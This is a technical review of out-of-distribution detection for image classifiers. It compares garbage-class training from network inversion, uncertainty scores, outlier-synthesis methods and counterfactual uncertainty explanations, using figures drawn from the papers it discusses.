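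The score also depends on whether it includes the garbage output. TIE's algorithm calculates UE from all n + 1 outputs, but for the threshold experiments Suhail and colleagues dropped the garbage output and rescaled the others to add up to 1. For example, an image might get 0.48 for the digit 7, 0.47 for garbage and 0.05 spread evenly over the other nine digits. With all 11 outputs, its UE is 0.60. Without the garbage output, the 7 rises to 0.91 and UE falls to 0.20. Dropping the garbage output therefore removes most of the evidence that the classifier was close to rejecting the image.

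### Which images belong in the garbage class?

A useful garbage class would contain images that look nothing like the data, especially those the classifier confidently accepts, and would exclude images that could pass for real. Neither putting every inverted image there nor using TIE's uncertainty filter achieves this.

| Inverted image | Where it should go | Every image excluded | TIE |
|---|---|---|---|
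| Unlike the data, uncertain | Garbage | Garbage | Garbage |
| Unlike the data, confident | Garbage | Garbage | Left out |
| Like the data, confident | Left out | Garbage | Left out |
| Like the data, uncertain | Left out | Garbage | Garbage |

Suhail and colleagues justify excluding every inverted image on the grounds that images from early in training are incoherent, because the input space is vast and the classifier has only partly learned its classes. An abstract on the NeurIPS website, also called *Network Inversion for Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection*, adds that these images' labels are "highly uncertain". This is a good reason to exclude the early images but not the late ones, which according to both texts begin to resemble the training data. Both also describe the cycle as continuing until this resemblance appears, and stopping promptly at that point would limit the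 damage from excluding realistic images.

The damage realistic images can do depends on the class weights. Suppose a generator has learned to draw perfect sevens, and the algorithm adds 1,000 of them to the garbage class in each of ten epochs. MNIST has about 6,000 real sevens. Without weights, the 10,000 garbage sevens would outnumber the real ones, and an ideal classifier would give a typical seven a 62.5% probability of being garbage. If the weights make every class count equally, and sevens make up one eleventh of the garbage class, the garbage sevens have 1/11 the total weight of the real ones. The garbage probability is then 1/12, or about 8%, so the classifier still recognises the seven but with less confidence.

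The weights protect the classifier less well if the generator lacks variety. Suppose all its sevens resemble the most typical 5% of the real ones. In that small region, the comparison is 1/11 for garbage against 1/20 for real sevens, so the garbage probability rises to about 65%. The classifier would then reject the most typical sevens. The accuracy that Suhail and colleagues report on familiar images suggests that nothing this severe happened in their experiments, although confidence could have fallen modestly without affecting accuracy.

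TIE's threshold should in principle prevent this, and Suhail and colleagues give two reasons for it. The threshold adapts to the classifier automatically, because it comes from the training images' current scores. It also progressively filters out uncertain reconstructions "while reinforcing confident class boundaries". The second reason holds only indirectly, since TIE keeps a confident generated image out of the garbage class but never adds it to the real class it resembles.

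The filter's weakness is that it relies on the confidence it is supposed to correct. If a classifier trained with TIE gives a probability of 0.999 to a counterfeit like those of Suhail and Sethi, the image's UE is 0.002, so it stays out of the garbage class and the next round of training does not correct the error. Confident counterfeits are the classifier's worst mistakes, and the older rule would have put them in the garbage class. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately trained on such images, but their MNIST result shows that this is not always enough.

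The filter may also put realistic images in the garbage. The earlier calculation gave an ideal output of 94% for the requested class, which corresponds to a UE of about 0.14. In the example with τ at 0.07, an image that minimizes the generator's loss would go into the garbage, even if it were a perfect seven. Early in training, when τ is much higher, the same score would keep it out. Whether realistic images are rejected in practice depends on the values of τ and on how far the cosine term pulls the images away from the ideal output.

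TIE doesn't show whether the filter helps, because it doesn't compare the two rules. It compares its classifier only with one whose garbage class contains just the original noise. *Network Inversion for Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Suhail, Shaik and colleagues, 2026), a student abstract for the 2026 AAAI conference, describes the older rule of excluding every image, yet all 16 of its accuracy figures match TIE's for the same four datasets. Two different training rules would hardly give identical results to a tenth of a percent, so at least one of the papers probably misdescribes the experiment that produced the numbers. This makes the filter's effect even harder to judge.

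The abstract also suggests, as future work, weighting each garbage image by its uncertainty. If higher uncertainty meant more weight, this would make the cut-off at τ gradual but keep its main weakness, because a counterfeit with low uncertainty would get almost no weight.

*An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) describes how Dai and colleagues train a separate model of the real images, PixelCNN++, to estimate how probable any image is, rather than relying on the classifier's confidence. They freeze this model and penalise the generator for images whose estimated density is above a threshold. A similar filter in TIE could keep realistic sevens out of the garbage class and leave counterfeits in it, however confident the classifier was about either. The filter would require training another model, and would be only as accurate as that model's density estimates.

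## How well do these classifiers reject unfamiliar data?

To test a classifier with a garbage class, Suhail and colleagues train it on one image dataset and show it test images from others, all of which it should reject. In 2024 they described such tests for two pairs of datasets, MNIST with FashionMNIST and SVHN with CIFAR-10, but gave no numerical results. The 2025 paper covers every combination of these four datasets. TIE adds CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, for a total of 30 combinations of training data and unfamiliar data.

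The networks are small, and Suhail and colleagues train them all from scratch. The MNIST and FashionMNIST classifiers have three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. The SVHN and CIFAR-10 classifiers have two more convolutional layers, and those for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are deeper.

### How many images reach the garbage class

In the 2025 paper, the classifiers put between 76.6% and 90.2% of the unfamiliar images in the garbage class, averaging 84%. In TIE, the average for the same 12 combinations is 94%. The uncertainty filter may not explain the higher average, because the 2026 conference abstract describing the older rule, without the filter, gives the same figures as TIE.

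TIE's baseline is a classifier whose garbage class contains only the original Gaussian noise. The table shows each classifier's results averaged over the five unfamiliar datasets.

| Trained on | Accuracy on own test images | Unfamiliar images rejected | Lowest of the five | Rejected with noise only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 97.0% | 89.5% (FashionMNIST) | 29.2% |
| FashionMNIST | 92.6% | 93.1% | 85.2% (MNIST) | 34.2% |
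| SVHN | 89.4% | 89.4% | 84.2% (TinyImageNet) | 34.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.5% | 89.3% | 81.4% (TinyImageNet) | 37.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.1% | 89.4% | 80.1% (CIFAR-10) | 32.6% |
| TinyImageNet | 54.8% | 87.6% | 81.7% (CIFAR-100) | 31.8% |

TIE rejects far more unfamiliar data than noise alone in every combination. The MNIST classifier, for example, rejects 89.5% of FashionMNIST images with TIE and 23.4% with noise alone. Adding an extra class is therefore not enough, and most of the rejection depends on the inverted images. But noise is a weak baseline. Suhail and colleagues don't compare TIE with an ordinary classifier that rejects images below a confidence threshold, or with a garbage class filled in some other way. They also give only one figure per combination, without showing how much the results vary between training runs.

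Training on the inverted images doesn't seem to reduce accuracy on familiar data. On all six datasets, TIE is between 0.6 and 2.6 percentage points more accurate than the noise baseline.

These accuracies also limit how many familiar images the classifiers can wrongly put in the garbage class. If putting a real digit there counts as an error, as it presumably does, the MNIST classifier rejects at most 0.9% of real digits. For TinyImageNet the limit is 45.2%, which rules out very little. Suhail and colleagues don't report how many errors are false rejections rather than confusions between real classes. Without that breakdown, a high rejection rate on unfamiliar data is hard to interpret, since a classifier that rejected everything would score 100%.

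Some of the "unfamiliar" images are also arguably familiar. MNIST and SVHN both contain the digits 0 to 9, so an SVHN classifier that reads a handwritten 7 as a 7 fails this test even though its answer is correct. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for OOD detection, counts an image as in-distribution if it belongs to a known class, even when its style has changed, as in a blurry picture of a dog. By that rule, MNIST digits would be in-distribution for an SVHN classifier.

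The photographic datasets overlap too. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 TinyImageNet images that overlap with the CIFAR datasets before using the rest as unfamiliar data. Suhail and colleagues don't mention doing this, so some of the images their CIFAR classifiers failed to reject may have belonged to a CIFAR class.

### Scoring the images that escape

TIE's second set of results covers only the unfamiliar images that the classifier assigned to a real class instead of the garbage class. Suhail and colleagues drop the garbage output and test whether a score can still identify these images as unfamiliar. They compare UE, their softmax-based uncertainty score, with three older scores.

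ODIN computes the softmax confidence after dividing the logits by a temperature and altering the image slightly in the direction that raises the confidence. The alteration tends to raise confidence more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, which makes the two easier to separate.

The energy score uses the logits fₖ directly:

E = −log Σ exp(fₖ).

Higher energy suggests a less familiar input. Unlike softmax confidence, energy reflects the overall size of the logits. With three classes, the logits (5, 1, 1) and (1, −3, −3) both give a softmax confidence of 96%, but their energies are −5.04 and −1.04. This can also mislead, because Hein and colleagues proved that the logits of a ReLU network can grow without limit far from the data, so a very strange input can have very low energy and look very familiar.

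Mahalanobis distance uses the features in one of the network's later layers instead of the logits. It measures how far an image's features are from the average for the nearest class, relative to how much the features of familiar images vary in each direction. Suppose the features have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.1 in another. An image 1 unit from the average in the first direction has a squared distance of (1/2)² = 0.25, while an image 1 unit away in the second has a squared distance of (1/0.1)² = 100.

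The next table gives the FPR@95%TPR for eight of the 30 combinations. The false positive rate here covers only escaped images, and an uninformative score would accept 95% of them.

| Trained on | Escaped images from | UE | ODIN | Energy | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 7.5% | 6.0% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| MNIST | SVHN | 45.5% | 33.8% | 22.5% | 0.04% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 66.8% | 45.7% | 51.2% | 8.8% |
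| SVHN | MNIST | 96.2% | 97.8% | 99.1% | 4.7% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 15.2% | 12.6% | 20.2% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 60.8% | 63.1% | 57.6% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 66.3% | 66.2% | 67.1% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 66.9% | 19.2% | 64.1% | 66.2% |

TIE's abstract claims "near-perfect OOD detection" for classifiers trained on MNIST or FashionMNIST, with an FPR@95%TPR of about zero. This claim is based on Mahalanobis distance, which accepts an average of 0.2% of the escaped images for MNIST and 3.0% for FashionMNIST. UE, the score TIE's algorithm uses, accepts 18% and 29%. For the classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, UE accepts about 70%.

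Mahalanobis distance doesn't work as well on photographs. It is almost useless for the CIFAR-10 classifier, where it accepts 90% to 95% of the escaped images from SVHN, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. For the SVHN classifier, it rejects nearly all the escaped handwritten digits but accepts about 80% of the escaped photographs. No score is best for every combination of classifier and unfamiliar data, and choosing the right one requires knowing what kind of unfamiliar images will appear. TIE is meant to work without that knowledge.

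UE does slightly worse than chance on the MNIST digits that the SVHN classifier fails to reject. These may be the digits that the classifier classifies correctly, in which case its confidence is reasonable.

### Adding the two steps together

The figures for escaped images make the whole system look worse than it is, because the garbage class catches most unfamiliar images first. The CIFAR-10 classifier puts 88.2% of SVHN images in the garbage class, so 11.8% escape. UE accepts 60.8% of those, which means about 7% of all the house numbers pass both steps (0.118 × 0.608 ≈ 0.07). The highest share among all 30 combinations is 14%, for CIFAR-100 images shown to the TinyImageNet classifier.

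This calculation assumes that both sets of results come from the same trained classifier, which Suhail and colleagues imply but don't state.

The garbage class catches about 88 of every 100 house numbers, and UE catches four or five of the remaining 12. Hein and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network accepted 78.3% of house numbers at a threshold that kept 95% of familiar images. TIE accepts far fewer, but it also rejects more familiar images, because the garbage class can take some of them before the threshold applies. The networks also differ, so the comparison is rough.

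The results for UE are hard to reconcile with a claim in the two earlier papers. Suhail and colleagues reported in 2024, and again in 2025, that the least confidently classified familiar image still received more confidence than any escaped unfamiliar image. They took this to suggest that a clear threshold exists. If it did, a single confidence cut-off would accept every familiar image and reject every escaped one, and the FPR@95%TPR would be zero.

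Neither paper gives figures for this claim. The claim would be surprising for the 2025 CIFAR-10 classifier, which misclassifies 15.5% of its test images and presumably has low confidence in at least a few of them. A single smudged or ambiguous test image would break the separation. In TIE, the lowest FPR@95%TPR for UE in any of the 30 combinations is 7.5%, and UE is nearly equivalent to softmax confidence when the classifier is confident. TIE trains its classifiers somewhat differently, so this result doesn't disprove the earlier claim, but it makes it hard to believe.

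The 7% figure also comes from experiments that don't run TIE as its algorithm specifies. They leave the garbage output out of UE and replace the algorithm's threshold (λ = 0.5) with one that keeps 95% of familiar images. Suhail and colleagues don't report how many familiar images the λ = 0.5 threshold rejects, or how many unfamiliar ones it accepts. A stricter threshold would accept fewer house numbers but reject more familiar images.

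### Generating outliers for each class

Inverting the classifier is one of several ways to obtain images for it to reject. Oberdiek, Fink and Rottmann (2022) use a GAN, *UQGAN*, to surround each class separately with such images. They first train an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. A generator then produces new codes for a chosen class. Training rewards the generator both for codes that resemble the real codes of that class and for codes whose reconstructed images the classifier places outside it. These goals conflict, so the generated images tend to lie near the edge of the class.

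The classifier has a separate yes-or-no output for each class, trained to be "no" for images generated around that class. Oberdiek and colleagues calculate two uncertainty estimates from these outputs. One is high when several classes fit the image, and the other is high when none does. Together they should separate an ambiguous digit from a photograph of a shoe, which UE can't do.

Their tests are harder than TIE's in one respect, because they train on half the classes of a dataset and include the other half among the unfamiliar images. They also train "oracle" classifiers on real examples from the unfamiliar datasets used in the test, to show what better outliers could achieve. The table gives the FPR@95%TPR for the same yes-or-no classifier in each case.

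| Trained on half of | No generated images | Generated images | Real outliers (oracle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 9.5% | 8.7% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.7% | 45.8% | 35.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 92.4% | 55.2% | 22.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 97.3% | 47.2% | 10.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the generated images close about four fifths of the gap between training without outliers and training with real ones. On MNIST, they make hardly any difference, and a deep ensemble trained without outliers does better, at 7.8%. On TinyImageNet, averaging repeated predictions with random neurons switched off improves the result from 47.2% to 13.7%, nearly as good as the oracle.

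However, the generated images can harm calibration. Oberdiek and colleagues measure the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy on familiar images. Adding generated images raises this error from 23.9% to 34.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 11.6% to 48.9% on TinyImageNet. Oberdiek and colleagues state in their abstract that the generated images don't significantly affect calibration, but that fits only the version with random neurons switched off, where the error is 10.9% on CIFAR-100 and 5.9% on TinyImageNet. Suhail and colleagues also claim calibrated uncertainty in TIE's abstract, but they report no measure of calibration.

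### Outliers made of features

A classifier can also learn from outliers created in its feature space, which avoids having to generate images. Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS) fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and samples points from its low-probability regions. It then trains the classifier to separate these points from real features by their energy.

Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, argue that real features often don't follow a Gaussian distribution. Their method, GCOS, creates artificial outliers by stepping away from a class's average in directions where its features hardly vary. It sets the step length so that an outlier's Mahalanobis distance falls between the 95th and 99th percentiles of the distances for held-out familiar images. The outlier is then unusual for the class, but not so far away that it is too easy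 to recognise.

Karzanov and Detyniecki test this on unfamiliar images that resemble the training data. The table gives the FPR@95%TPR, with energy as the score.

| Unfamiliar images | No outliers | VOS | GCOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in different colours | 32.5% | 18.5% | 1.0% |
| Similar dog breeds | 80.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Defective industrial products | 27.7% | 70.8% | 23.1% |
| Other eye diseases | 81.5% | 80.0% | 73.0% |

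VOS made the classifier much worse at detecting defective products, so training on badly placed outliers can be worse than training on none. On that task, GCOS also did worse than NCIS, which generates outliers with a diffusion model and had a rate of 3.1%. GCOS had the lowest rate on the eye diseases, but still accepted nearly three quarters of them. The recoloured digits raise the same question as MNIST and SVHN, since changing a digit's colour doesn't change which digit it is.

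Some of the comparisons in this paper look unreliable. Without outlier training, energy has an AUROC of 0.88 on the dog breeds, but the largest logit has only 0.58. The largest logit usually dominates energy, and the AUROCs of the two scores differ by less than 0.01 in all the results Zhang and colleagues give for both. Karzanov and Detyniecki probably calculated the two scores from different networks or with different settings. This discrepancy affects the comparison with scores for ordinary classifiers more than the comparison between GCOS and VOS.

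VOS also did badly on street scenes. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026), an object detector trained without outliers beat VOS on every benchmark, although on one of them it found far more objects than VOS but also raised five times as many false alarms. The paper's own method adds synthetic objects to street photographs and trains the detector to find them.

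### Results on a shared benchmark

These papers use different datasets and networks, so their results are hard to compare. OpenOOD v1.5 compares methods using the same datasets and network. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 three times for each method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and 200 classes of ImageNet. They kept separate data for choosing settings and made sure that the training outliers and test outliers came from different classes. Near-OOD images resemble the training data, such as CIFAR-100 photographs for a CIFAR-10 classifier, while far-OOD images are more obviously different, such as house numbers.

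The table gives the AUROC for the methods most relevant here. OpenGAN trains a GAN and uses its discriminator, which learns to tell real samples from generated ones, as the detector. Outlier exposure trains the classifier on real images from unrelated classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
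| Softmax confidence | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 | 0.833 | 0.901 |
| ODIN | 0.829 | 0.880 | 0.799 | 0.793 | 0.803 | 0.917 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.809 | 0.798 | 0.825 | 0.909 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.587 | 0.694 | 0.619 | 0.747 |
| OpenGAN | 0.537 | 0.546 | 0.660 | 0.679 | 0.598 | 0.732 |
| VOS | 0.877 | 0.908 | 0.809 | 0.813 | 0.825 | 0.910 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.948 | 0.960 | 0.883 | 0.814 | 0.848 | 0.890 |

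VOS is hardly better than using the energy score with a normally trained network, and OpenGAN is close to chance on CIFAR-10. Mahalanobis distance does poorly on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, so its near-perfect results in TIE are probably due largely to the simplicity of MNIST and FashionMNIST.

Training on real outliers helps most when they resemble the unfamiliar test images. For the CIFAR classifiers, Zhang and colleagues took outliers from ImageNet classes whose photographs are similar to those in TinyImageNet, one of the near-OOD test sets. The near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 rose from about 0.80 to 0.88. But on far-OOD images for ImageNet-200, outlier exposure did slightly worse than plain softmax confidence. This supports using inverted images, which don't depend on a guess about what the classifier will encounter, though it doesn't show that they cover the kinds of images it will encounter.

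Another finding is less encouraging for TIE, which changes how the network is trained and was tested only up to TinyImageNet. Special training methods did best on the small CIFAR datasets, but on ImageNet they generally did no better than scores applied to a normally trained network. On the full 1,000 classes of ImageNet, ASH, a score that simplifies the network's internal activations, had the best AUROC for both near-OOD and far-OOD images.

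More recent methods have improved on these results. *RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025) uses the order in which a classifier ranks all the classes, and needs no outliers. For a picture of a cat, for example, a classifier might usually rank "dog" and "deer" just below "cat". An unfamiliar image may also get a high probability for "cat", but the other classes are less likely to appear in the usual order. Denipitiyage and colleagues report the best result so far on TinyImageNet as a near-OOD test, reducing the FPR@95%TPR by 4.3%.

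A limited search found no like-for-like comparison between TIE and any of these methods. OpenOOD v1.5 predates the garbage-class papers and doesn't include their method. TIE uses some of the same unfamiliar datasets for CIFAR-10, but it reports only the share of unfamiliar images assigned to the garbage class, not the share of familiar images assigned there, and an AUROC can't be calculated from that alone. Its CIFAR-10 network is also much less accurate on familiar images than the benchmark's ResNet-18 (85.5% against 95.1%). On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset, TIE's deeper network is slightly more accurate than the ResNet-18 (78.1% against 77.3%).

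### Larger networks

The garbage class grows quickly with the number of classes, although Suhail and colleagues describe their approach as scalable. At TIE's rate of about 1,000 images per class in each of 20 epochs, TinyImageNet needs about four million garbage images, compared with 100,000 real training images. The full ImageNet would need about 20 million, compared with 1.2 million real ones. The generator would also have to produce convincing inputs for 1,000 classes at a much higher resolution.

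Large pretrained models may make outlier training less necessary. Zhang and colleagues tested two of them on ImageNet with simple scores. CLIP, which learns to match images with text, was much better than a normally trained classifier at detecting far-OOD images, but its near-OOD results were mixed. DINOv2 learns image features without labels. With a single linear layer trained on top, it beat the normally trained classifier in every OOD test and was also more accurate on familiar images. But both models had been trained on huge image collections, so images outside ImageNet's classes weren't necessarily new to them.

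## What happens when the search targets the uncertainty score itself?

Autoinverse searches for designs that will work by changing an input to lower a model's uncertainty. Other researchers use the same operation to explain why a model is uncertain about an input, by finding a small change that would remove the uncertainty. The operation can also find inputs whose uncertainty score is low but shouldn't be. The optimiser can't distinguish these from inputs with a genuinely low uncertainty, because it uses only the score, which falls in both cases.

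### Explaining a model's doubt

In *Getting a CLUE*, Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) introduced Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations, or CLUE. A counterfactual explanation is an altered input that would have led to a different output, such as a loan application with a higher income that the bank's model would have approved. CLUE looks for an altered input on which the model is more certain. If a handwritten digit could be a 4 or a 9, CLUE might close the gap at the top, which shows that the gap made the model uncertain.

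The model is a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. In practice, Antorán and colleagues draw many sets of weights with an MCMC method (300 sets for MNIST) and average their predictions. For a classifier, they measure uncertainty by the entropy of the averaged class probabilities,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same.

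CLUE doesn't change the pixels directly. It uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a kind of autoencoder that can also generate new images from codes. For MNIST, a code has 20 numbers. The set of possible codes is the latent space. CLUE searches it for the code z that minimises

H(D(z)) + λ · ‖D(z) − x₀‖₁,

where D is the decoder, the part of the VAE that turns a code into an image, x₀ is the original image and the second term adds up the absolute changes to the pixels. The search starts from the code of the original image and takes at most 35 gradient steps.

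Suppose the ambiguous digit has an entropy of 0.69 (all numbers here are made up). Closing the gap lowers the entropy to 0.05 and adds a penalty of 0.30 for changed pixels, for a total of 0.35. Redrawing the digit as a perfect 7 lowers the entropy to 0.01 but adds a penalty of 1.20, for a total of 1.21. CLUE therefore closes the gap, because that gives the lower total.

Antorán and colleagues tested CLUE on MNIST and four tabular datasets covering law students' academic performance (LSAT), criminal reoffending (COMPAS), wine quality and credit-card defaults. On each dataset, they explained roughly the 20% most uncertain test examples.

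They also ran a user study with LSAT and COMPAS. In each question, participants saw an example the model was uncertain about next to a similar one it was certain about, then predicted whether the model would be certain about a third. The versions of the study differed only in where the certain example came from. Ten graduate students in machine learning took each version, which had 18 questions.

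| Source of the certain example | All questions | Model certain about the third example | Model uncertain about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.2% | 71.0% | 96.3% |
| Chosen by a person | 62.2% | 38.0% | 92.5% |
| Random test example | 61.7% | 31.0% | 100% |
| One gradient step on the input | 52.8% | 20.9% | 92.5% |

Almost all of CLUE's advantage came from the questions where the model was certain. Without CLUE, participants mostly answered "uncertain", which was right for eight of the 18 questions. The study is good evidence that CLUE helps people predict when this kind of model will be uncertain, but it doesn't test whether the model's uncertainty is justified.

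### More than one explanation

An input can have several explanations, because different changes may remove the same uncertainty. Antorán and colleagues find some of them by adding a little noise to the starting code and repeating the search. One COMPAS example is a woman over 45 with a felony charge and one prior conviction. The model becomes more certain if the charge is a misdemeanour and she has no prior conviction, or if the same record belongs to a man between 25 and 45. A search from another starting point did not lower the uncertainty enough.

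*δ-CLUE* (2021) searches systematically for several explanations, returning a varied set of low-uncertainty inputs whose codes all lie within a distance δ of the original's code. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) adds ∇-CLUE, which directly optimises the set's variety, and GLAM-CLUE, which summarises CLUE's explanations so that practitioners can audit a model without reading them one at a time.

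### Using an ensemble instead of a generative model

CLUE needs a generative model, which takes effort to train and may not suit complex data. Schut, Costabello and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, use only a deep ensemble of classifiers. Their goal differs slightly from CLUE's in that they look for a small change that moves an input into a chosen class, such as turning a 9 into a 4. They want the result to be realistic and unambiguous, and take low epistemic uncertainty as a sign of the first and low aleatoric uncertainty as a sign of the second.

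Schut and colleagues prove that a search minimising the cross-entropy for the chosen class doesn't need a separate entropy penalty. The cross-entropy is zero only when the ensemble's average probability for that class is 1, and then the entropy is zero too. A high average probability also requires the ensemble's members to agree. If ten members give the class an average probability of 0.99, their shortfalls from 1 add up to 0.1, so no member can give it a probability below 0.9.

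Their algorithm repeatedly finds the input variable, such as a pixel, with the largest effect on the objective and changes it by a fixed amount. It stops when the ensemble's confidence passes a threshold. Apart from using an ensemble and picking the variable differently, this is JSMA, an existing method for fooling classifiers. The explanations can therefore be realistic only if the ensemble's confidence is low on unrealistic images.

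Schut and colleagues measure realism with IM1, which is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on the new class divided by the error of one trained on the original class. A score below 1 means the altered input looks more like the new class than the original. They compare their method with JSMA and with an autoencoder-based method by Van Looveren and Klaise.

| Dataset | IM1: ensemble | IM1: autoencoder method | IM1: JSMA | Total change: ensemble | Total change: autoencoder method |
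|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.98 | 1.12 | 1.11 | 38.3 | 47.7 |
| Breast cancer | 0.89 | 2.81 | 1.06 | 2.57 | 1.27 |
| Boston housing | 0.85 | 2.55 | 1.50 | 1.47 | 0.73 |

The ensemble gives the most realistic results on all three datasets, though on the two tabular datasets it changes the input about twice as much as the autoencoder method. On MNIST, a score of 0.98 means the altered digits resemble the new class only slightly more than the old one, and their strokes are less smooth than real handwriting. The breast-cancer comparison may be too favourable to the ensemble, because the autoencoder method scored worse in this experiment than in its own paper. Realism improved as the ensemble grew, but levelled off after about ten members.

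### Newer versions

*Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately. While the chosen class has a probability below 0.5, the search raises that probability and lowers epistemic uncertainty. Once the probability reaches 0.5, the search also lowers aleatoric uncertainty. A path from a 9 to a 4 has to pass through images that could be either, so penalising aleatoric uncertainty from the start could keep the search among the 9s.

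The method also adds up the uncertainty over a small ball around the candidate instead of measuring it at one point. This should make the search less likely to stop at a point with an unusually low score, but it won't help if the score is wrong throughout the ball.

In *TRUST*, Harikumar and Rana (2025) use the search to produce a new reliability score. For each test image, they look for a small change that raises the classifier's confidence in its predicted label towards 1. They then compare the features of the original and altered images by cosine similarity. If the features hardly change, the prediction counts as reliable. This reasoning depends on the search ending near a typical training example. If it ends instead at a nearby meaningless image that the classifier labels with high confidence, a bad prediction could get a good score.

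### When the search leaves the data

Antorán and colleagues' comparison shows what the generative model contributes to CLUE. Their simplest baseline, the gradient step in the user study, changes the input in the direction that lowers the uncertainty fastest. On one MNIST digit, this produced a noisy image with low entropy, which they call an adversarial example for uncertainty. The table gives averages over the uncertain test examples for MNIST and COMPAS.

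| Dataset | Method | Fall in entropy | Distance to nearest training example |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gradient step | 0.601 | 6.9 |
| MNIST | CLUE | 0.628 | 4.4 |
| COMPAS | Gradient step | 0.265 | 8.0 |
| COMPAS | CLUE | 0.014 | 0.07 |

On COMPAS, the gradient step lowered the entropy about 19 times as much as CLUE did, but the inputs it produced were about 120 times as far from the training data as CLUE's. Anyone who judged the two methods by the score alone would pick the gradient step. CLUE stayed close to the data but hardly lowered the uncertainty, so for many people in the dataset, its explanations may account for little of the model's uncertainty.

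### Holes in the uncertainty

A search can leave the data and still lower the uncertainty score because the score has holes, which are regions far from the data where the model is confident for no good reason. Smith and Gal (2018) mapped some of them in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*. They trained a network on MNIST and, like GUIDe, estimated its uncertainty with dropout, which repeats each prediction with random neurons switched off. They also trained a VAE with a two-dimensional latent space so that they could draw the space as a map. They then decoded images from points across the map and measured the network's uncertainty about each one.

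To isolate epistemic uncertainty, they used mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Mutual information is high when the individual predictions are confident but contradict one another. The table shows the calculation for three cases where the only possible labels are 4 and 9.

| Probability of a 4 in repeated predictions | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
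|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Half 0.99, half 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| Always 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The first row fits an ambiguous digit, and the second fits an unfamiliar image. The third fits a clear 4 but also a meaningless image in a hole.

Near the data, the mutual information behaved sensibly, staying low for ambiguous digits between two classes, where entropy was high. Farther from the data, the map had large areas where the decoded images were nonsense but the network was still confident. One of these images is a shapeless blot that the network labels a 2.

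Mutual information can't reveal a confident mistake, because it never exceeds the entropy of the average prediction. A search that makes the average prediction nearly certain also forces mutual information, the estimate of epistemic uncertainty, to be low, even if the search doesn't target it. This limit applies to the ensemble method of Schut and colleagues, and to any attempt to detect counterfeit inputs by adding mutual information to a classifier whose average prediction is already nearly certain.

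Smith and Gal also tested both measures on photographs of cats and dogs. They altered photographs slightly to change the network's label, then checked how well its uncertainty distinguished them from unaltered and merely noisy photographs. For two attacks that work in many small steps, dropout entropy had an AUROC between 0.05 and 0.07, which means the network was nearly always more certain about the altered photographs. Mutual information did better, at 0.66 to 0.73, but an attack that targeted it directly, instead of the label, would probably lower its AUROC.

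Rabanser (2025) shows in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that whoever trains a network can also create holes deliberately, by choosing weights that make its confidence misleading in a selected region while keeping its labels accurate.

### Do ensembles close the holes?

Smith and Gal attribute the holes to dropout. Its repeated predictions come from small variations on one trained network, while quite different networks might fit the training data equally well. They therefore trained several dropout networks from different random starts and pooled the predictions. Even a small ensemble removed some of the confident areas from the map. They warn that the ensemble may not represent all the networks that fit the data.

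In a second paper, *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, Gal and Smith (2018) ask what a perfect uncertainty estimate would do. They prove that a Bayesian network has no adversarial examples if it meets two conditions. It must classify every training example, and every harmless variation of one, with certainty, and its epistemic uncertainty must exceed a threshold everywhere outside small balls around those points. The proof is easy because the second condition rules out holes by definition. Gal and Smith say they don't prove that such a network exists.

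Their experiments test how close a real network can come. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow form of MCMC that many researchers consider the best available approximation for Bayesian networks. They trained the network on digits generated by a model that let them calculate how probable each image was. The network's mutual information rose as images became less probable, as it should. They then attacked the network with an optimiser that could change each pixel by up to 0.1. The attack changed the label of 14% of images, compared with 10% for random noise of the same size. For an ordinary network, the attack changed 52% of labels and the noise changed 3%.

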